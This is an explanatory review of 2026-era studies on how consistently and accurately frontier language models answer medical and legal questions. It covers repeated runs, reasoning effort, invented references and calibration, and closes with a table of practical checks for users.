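*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested two modes of ChatGPT on 193 multiple-choice questions from an official sample paper for MRCP Part 1, an exam that doctors in the UK take to progress in internal medicine. GPT-5.2 Instant reasons little before answering, while GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons for longer. Each mode answered every question three times. Readers can work out from the published totals how often the errors repeated.

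| | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of 579 | 549 (94.8%) | 563 (97.2%) |
| Questions missed in all three runs | 9 | 1 |
| Questions missed in one or two runs | 3 | 10 |

Thinking was more accurate than Instant but less repeatable. Its three runs included both right and wrong answers on ten questions, compared with three for Instant. A user who compares runs is still better off with Thinking, because the comparison would have given a warning on ten of the 11 questions that Thinking ever missed, but perhaps on only three of Instant's 12. When the three runs were all right or all wrong, Thinking was right on 182 of 183 questions and Instant on 181 of 190.

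These counts are small, and a split as uneven as three to ten would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The two modes may also differ in more than their reasoning. Longer reasoning did cause at least one error. On a question about how a drug disturbs the body's electrolytes, Thinking identified the right mechanism, dismissed it as "too trivial" and chose a wrong answer in two of its three runs.

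Experiments that change only the effort setting find modest gains for strong models. In *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering*, GPT-5 scored 95.0% at low effort, 95.4% at medium and 96.5% at high, with overlapping margins of error. The much smaller GPT-5-nano, which had more room to improve, rose from 77.3% to 83.1%. In *Medmarks* (2026), a large collection of medical tests, higher effort helped OpenAI's two open-weight models on all but two datasets. But longer reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. In *EpiQAL* (2026), a test of epidemiology questions, GPT-5-mini reasoned about ten times longer at high effort than at low, yet its accuracy barely changed on one of the two question sets.

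Results are more mixed on tasks closer to a doctor's daily work. Diyasena and colleagues cite a study of radiology guidelines in which GPT-5 Thinking scored 96.5% and Instant scored 88.5%. They also cite a study in which GPT-5.2 rated patients' physical fitness for anaesthesia, and Instant agreed with specialists in 75% of cases while Thinking agreed in 68.8%.

### Repeated runs on the same patient

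In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change their advice. They wrote 100 fictional cases of kidney disease and asked four models which kidney-protecting drugs each patient should be taking but wasn't. They gave each model every case three times, at temperature zero.

| Model | Cases with the same advice in all three runs | Cases with a factual error about drugs |
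|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60% | 18% |

The most consistent model made more factual errors than two of the others, so consistency alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. Yeh and colleagues suggest that R1's long reasoning may give small early differences more chance to change the answer, but they did not test this.

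Their most useful finding concerns 20 patients with almost no kidney function. The main international guideline makes no recommendation on whether to start such patients on one class of blood-pressure drugs. GPT-5.4 recommended the drugs for all 11 patients who were not on dialysis and for none of the nine who were. The researchers consider this policy defensible and do not count it as a medical error. But a hospital with a different policy probably wouldn't notice the difference by running GPT-5.4 again. Asking another model would have helped, since Grok recommended the drugs for six of the nine dialysis patients, while Gemini and R1 each recommended them for only two of the 20 patients.

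Individual answers can also change between runs even when the average score is stable. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions about clinical records in five separate runs. The standard deviation of its overall score was at most 0.4 points, but agreement on individual questions was between 0.865 and 0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement. Similarly, in *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a study of knee replacement patients, three runs had nearly the same average, but any two of them differed on 14 to 20 of 408 classifications.

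Older results varied far more. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of AI advice on cancer treatment, describes one group of 362 patients for whom 32% of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent, and another group for whom Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time.

### Mistakes that models share

A second model offers less protection when both models fail on the same cases. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 2,005 decisions about cancer care to nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine failed on the same 42.1% of the decisions.

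That figure probably overstates the problem. For 419 of the decisions, the reference answer was whatever the doctors did in a published case report, and journals tend to publish unusual cases. All the models failed the same 35.7% of the 1,586 decisions taken from treatment guidelines. The scoring software also relied partly on matching words, so it may have rejected some acceptable answers. And two models can fail the same case in different ways, so comparing their answers would still show that something was wrong.

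Zhang and colleagues also found that on 3% to 9% of the decisions, models described the correct next step in their reasoning but did not choose it as their answer. More reasoning would not necessarily help in these cases, because the reasoning already included the correct step.

### A perfect score on one legal dispute

GPT-5 was completely consistent when *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested it on a legal dispute that other researchers had earlier put to 61 US federal judges. A passenger hurt in a car crash had suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and disfigurement. The judge had to choose between Kansas law, which caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which has no cap. The case had eight versions, which varied where the crash happened, which state's court heard the case and which party seemed more sympathetic.

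GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, 25 for each version, while the human judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also had a perfect score, and some older models without reasoning did slightly worse than the judges. But the experiment did not vary how long any one model reasoned, so it can't show that reasoning caused the difference in scores.

The 200 runs also cover only one dispute, with all the relevant law in the prompt, and the correct answer is debatable. Half the versions used a flexible legal standard that may have given judges some discretion, and the judges tended to avoid the cap, perhaps because they thought it unfair to a badly injured woman. If they were right, GPT-5 made the same mistake every time, and repeating the case would not have revealed it.

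Earlier models were inconsistent on harder disputes. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) used 500 difficult questions based on real court cases and ran each one 20 times with identical text and the temperature at zero. Leading models of the time sometimes gave different answers about which party should win. According to Posner and Saran, some did so on as many as half of the questions.

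Model output on open-ended legal work still varies between runs. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model read court judgments and listed the legal issues in them. Two runs each found about 80 issues, of which 63 appeared in both. The model agreed with human experts about as much as it agreed with itself.

None of these experiments covers financial decisions. The product recommendations that Jack and colleagues collected are a closer parallel to investment advice, because both have many acceptable answers. Higher effort did not make those recommendations more consistent, but advice on funds or loans would need to be tested separately.

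### Does more reasoning prevent invented facts?

Reasoning can't supply a fact, such as a drug dose or a court ruling, that is in neither the model nor the prompt. It can also make the model more likely to guess. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented facts more often than the earlier o1 on PersonQA, the company's test of questions about people. But o3 and o1 differ in many ways, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning length.

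In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long each of 14 models reasoned. The models answered factual questions from memory, and most had instructions to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. Longer reasoning rarely improved accuracy by much, and several models gave more wrong answers. On one test, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini got wrong rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. GPT-5's rose by 9 points.

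Most of the new errors were on questions that a model had previously declined to answer. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, the share was 95%. Suppose a model answers 40 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 40. With more reasoning, it attempts 18 of the 40 it had declined and gets three right. Its accuracy rises from 40% to 43%, but its wrong answers rise from 20 to 35. A doctor who can look up a missing answer would be better off using the model with less reasoning.

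Turning reasoning on, as distinct from making it longer, can help models recall facts they already store. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95% to 98% of the facts when given the text that led up to them, so the information was stored in the models. Without reasoning, models like these could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25% to 33% of the facts. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly.

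Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why this works. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy on one test from 20.6% to 26.2%, apparently because the extra tokens gave the model more computation. The benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,048 tokens, then shrank. Real reasoning helped more because it brought up related facts that led the model to the answer. But when some of those facts were false, the final answer was much more likely to be false too.

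Some reasoning therefore helps a model recall what it has learned, but much longer reasoning mostly adds guesses. Longer reasoning also does little about facts the model has learned wrongly, and *m1* (2025), an early study of medical reasoning, found that it failed to correct them.

References need particular care. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered 203 orthopaedic exam questions, and researchers checked the references in 88 of its answers. They found invented or misrepresented references in 50% of the wrong answers and 15.9% of the right ones, or 33% overall. The sample included all 44 wrong answers but only 44 of the 159 right ones, so the rate across the whole exam was probably nearer 23%. Answers with bad references were more likely to be wrong, but half of the wrong answers had sound references.

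All of these models are older than the flagship models of late 2026, so the results can't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 invents a fact.

### Does confidence match accuracy?

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 200 answers with 90% confidence, about 180 should be correct. If only 160 are, it is overconfident by ten percentage points.

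Longer reasoning could improve calibration by giving a model time to notice doubts, or worsen it by producing more arguments for a first guess. Zhao and colleagues saw the second pattern in gpt-oss-20b. In one chain, the model moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", supporting the wrong date with made-up details. At high effort, its wrong answers first appeared earlier in the chain and came up again more often. These traces show how overconfidence can develop, but they come from one model, and the researchers did not compare its stated confidence with its accuracy.

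Expressions of doubt are hard to interpret across companies. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models hedged on 39% of the elementary questions they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The team didn't examine right answers. If Anthropic's models hedge just as often when they are right, the hedging doesn't help a user find the errors.

An organisation can run its own calibration test by asking for a probability with every answer and repeating the test at each effort level. It has to keep track of unfinished responses. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), a response from Claude Opus 5 that hit the token limit too early contained no readable probability. These responses probably come mostly from difficult questions, so leaving them out would make the model look more accurate, and perhaps better calibrated, than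 it is.

### What users can do

| Practice | What it can catch | What it can't catch | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at the effort level used in deployment | gains or losses caused by the setting | failures on kinds of case missing from the test | direct experiment |
| Repeat runs and flag disagreement | errors that vary | errors that repeat | measured disagreement, but no trial of flagging |
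| Reword the case | errors tied to one wording | mistaken beliefs that survive rewording | tests on elementary questions |
| Check an outside source | invented facts and references | omissions, and errors in the source | direct test for legal references |
| Detect cut-off answers | blanks that software might read as "no" | complete but wrong answers | counts of failures, plus reasoning |
| Leave irreversible decisions to a person | errors that the person recognises | errors that the person shares or overlooks | reasoning only |

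None of these studies tested whether the practices lead to better decisions by doctors or lawyers.

Testers should run a model at the effort level it will be used at, because results from a lower level can mislead. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), researchers developed a prompt for checking clinical notes on a model with its reasoning turned off. When they ran the same prompt at high effort, with a larger token limit, its score rose from 0.546 to 0.669. Testers should also record reasoning tokens, because the same effort level doesn't guarantee the same amount of reasoning. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reasoned on 21.8% of requests in one maximum-effort set-up and on 68.3% in another.

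The test also needs enough different cases. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 1%, an organisation needs to test about 300 cases and find no errors. Running one case 300 times would only measure the error rate on that case.

When a model is run more than once on the same case, each run should start in a new conversation so that the model can't see its previous answers. Two runs often miss an unstable case. If a model fails a case a third of the time and there are two possible answers, two runs will give different answers 44% of the time, and five runs will do so 86% of the time. When the answers differ, a person should review the case, because the majority answer can be wrong. Testing the method first on cases with known answers will show how many of the model's errors it would miss.

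Rewording a question can expose some errors that repeating it can't. Among the 12 best models that Kelly and colleagues tested, a model that failed any question in a family of four similar ones usually failed only one. A doctor could reorder the facts of a case or describe them in different terms. Rewording can also raise false alarms, especially for open-ended requests, and a change that alters the medical facts makes the comparison meaningless.

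**Checking sources.** Different runs of the model in *From Judgments to Issues* invented different legal references. The researchers deleted any reference that did not appear in the judgment. This kind of check doesn't show whether a genuine reference supports the claim, so someone still has to read the cited source. It also doesn't detect omissions, such as an allergy missing from a summary of a patient's notes.

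If a model hits its output limit before answering, software that checks for drug interactions must not treat the empty response as "no interaction found". It should detect the cut-off, try again with a higher token limit and pass the case to a person if that fails. Refusals need the same treatment. In Kelly and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 5.5 hit the output limit in only 2.0% of its runs, but those runs affected 14.7% of the question families.

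A person should approve a prescription, court filing or payment before it takes effect, even if repeated runs of the model all agree. Reviewers may do better if they form their own view before reading the model's answer, since a persuasive explanation may not reflect how the model reached that answer. Human review can also be unreliable, as the judges' split decisions on a routine dispute show.

A hospital that wants to compare two runs of a medical agent also has to record the agent's orders without carrying them out, or the patient could receive both prescriptions. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) used this method to test whether medical agents issue the same orders when they repeat a task. It tested two small open-weight models whose failure rates can't be applied to frontier systems, but its method is widely useful.
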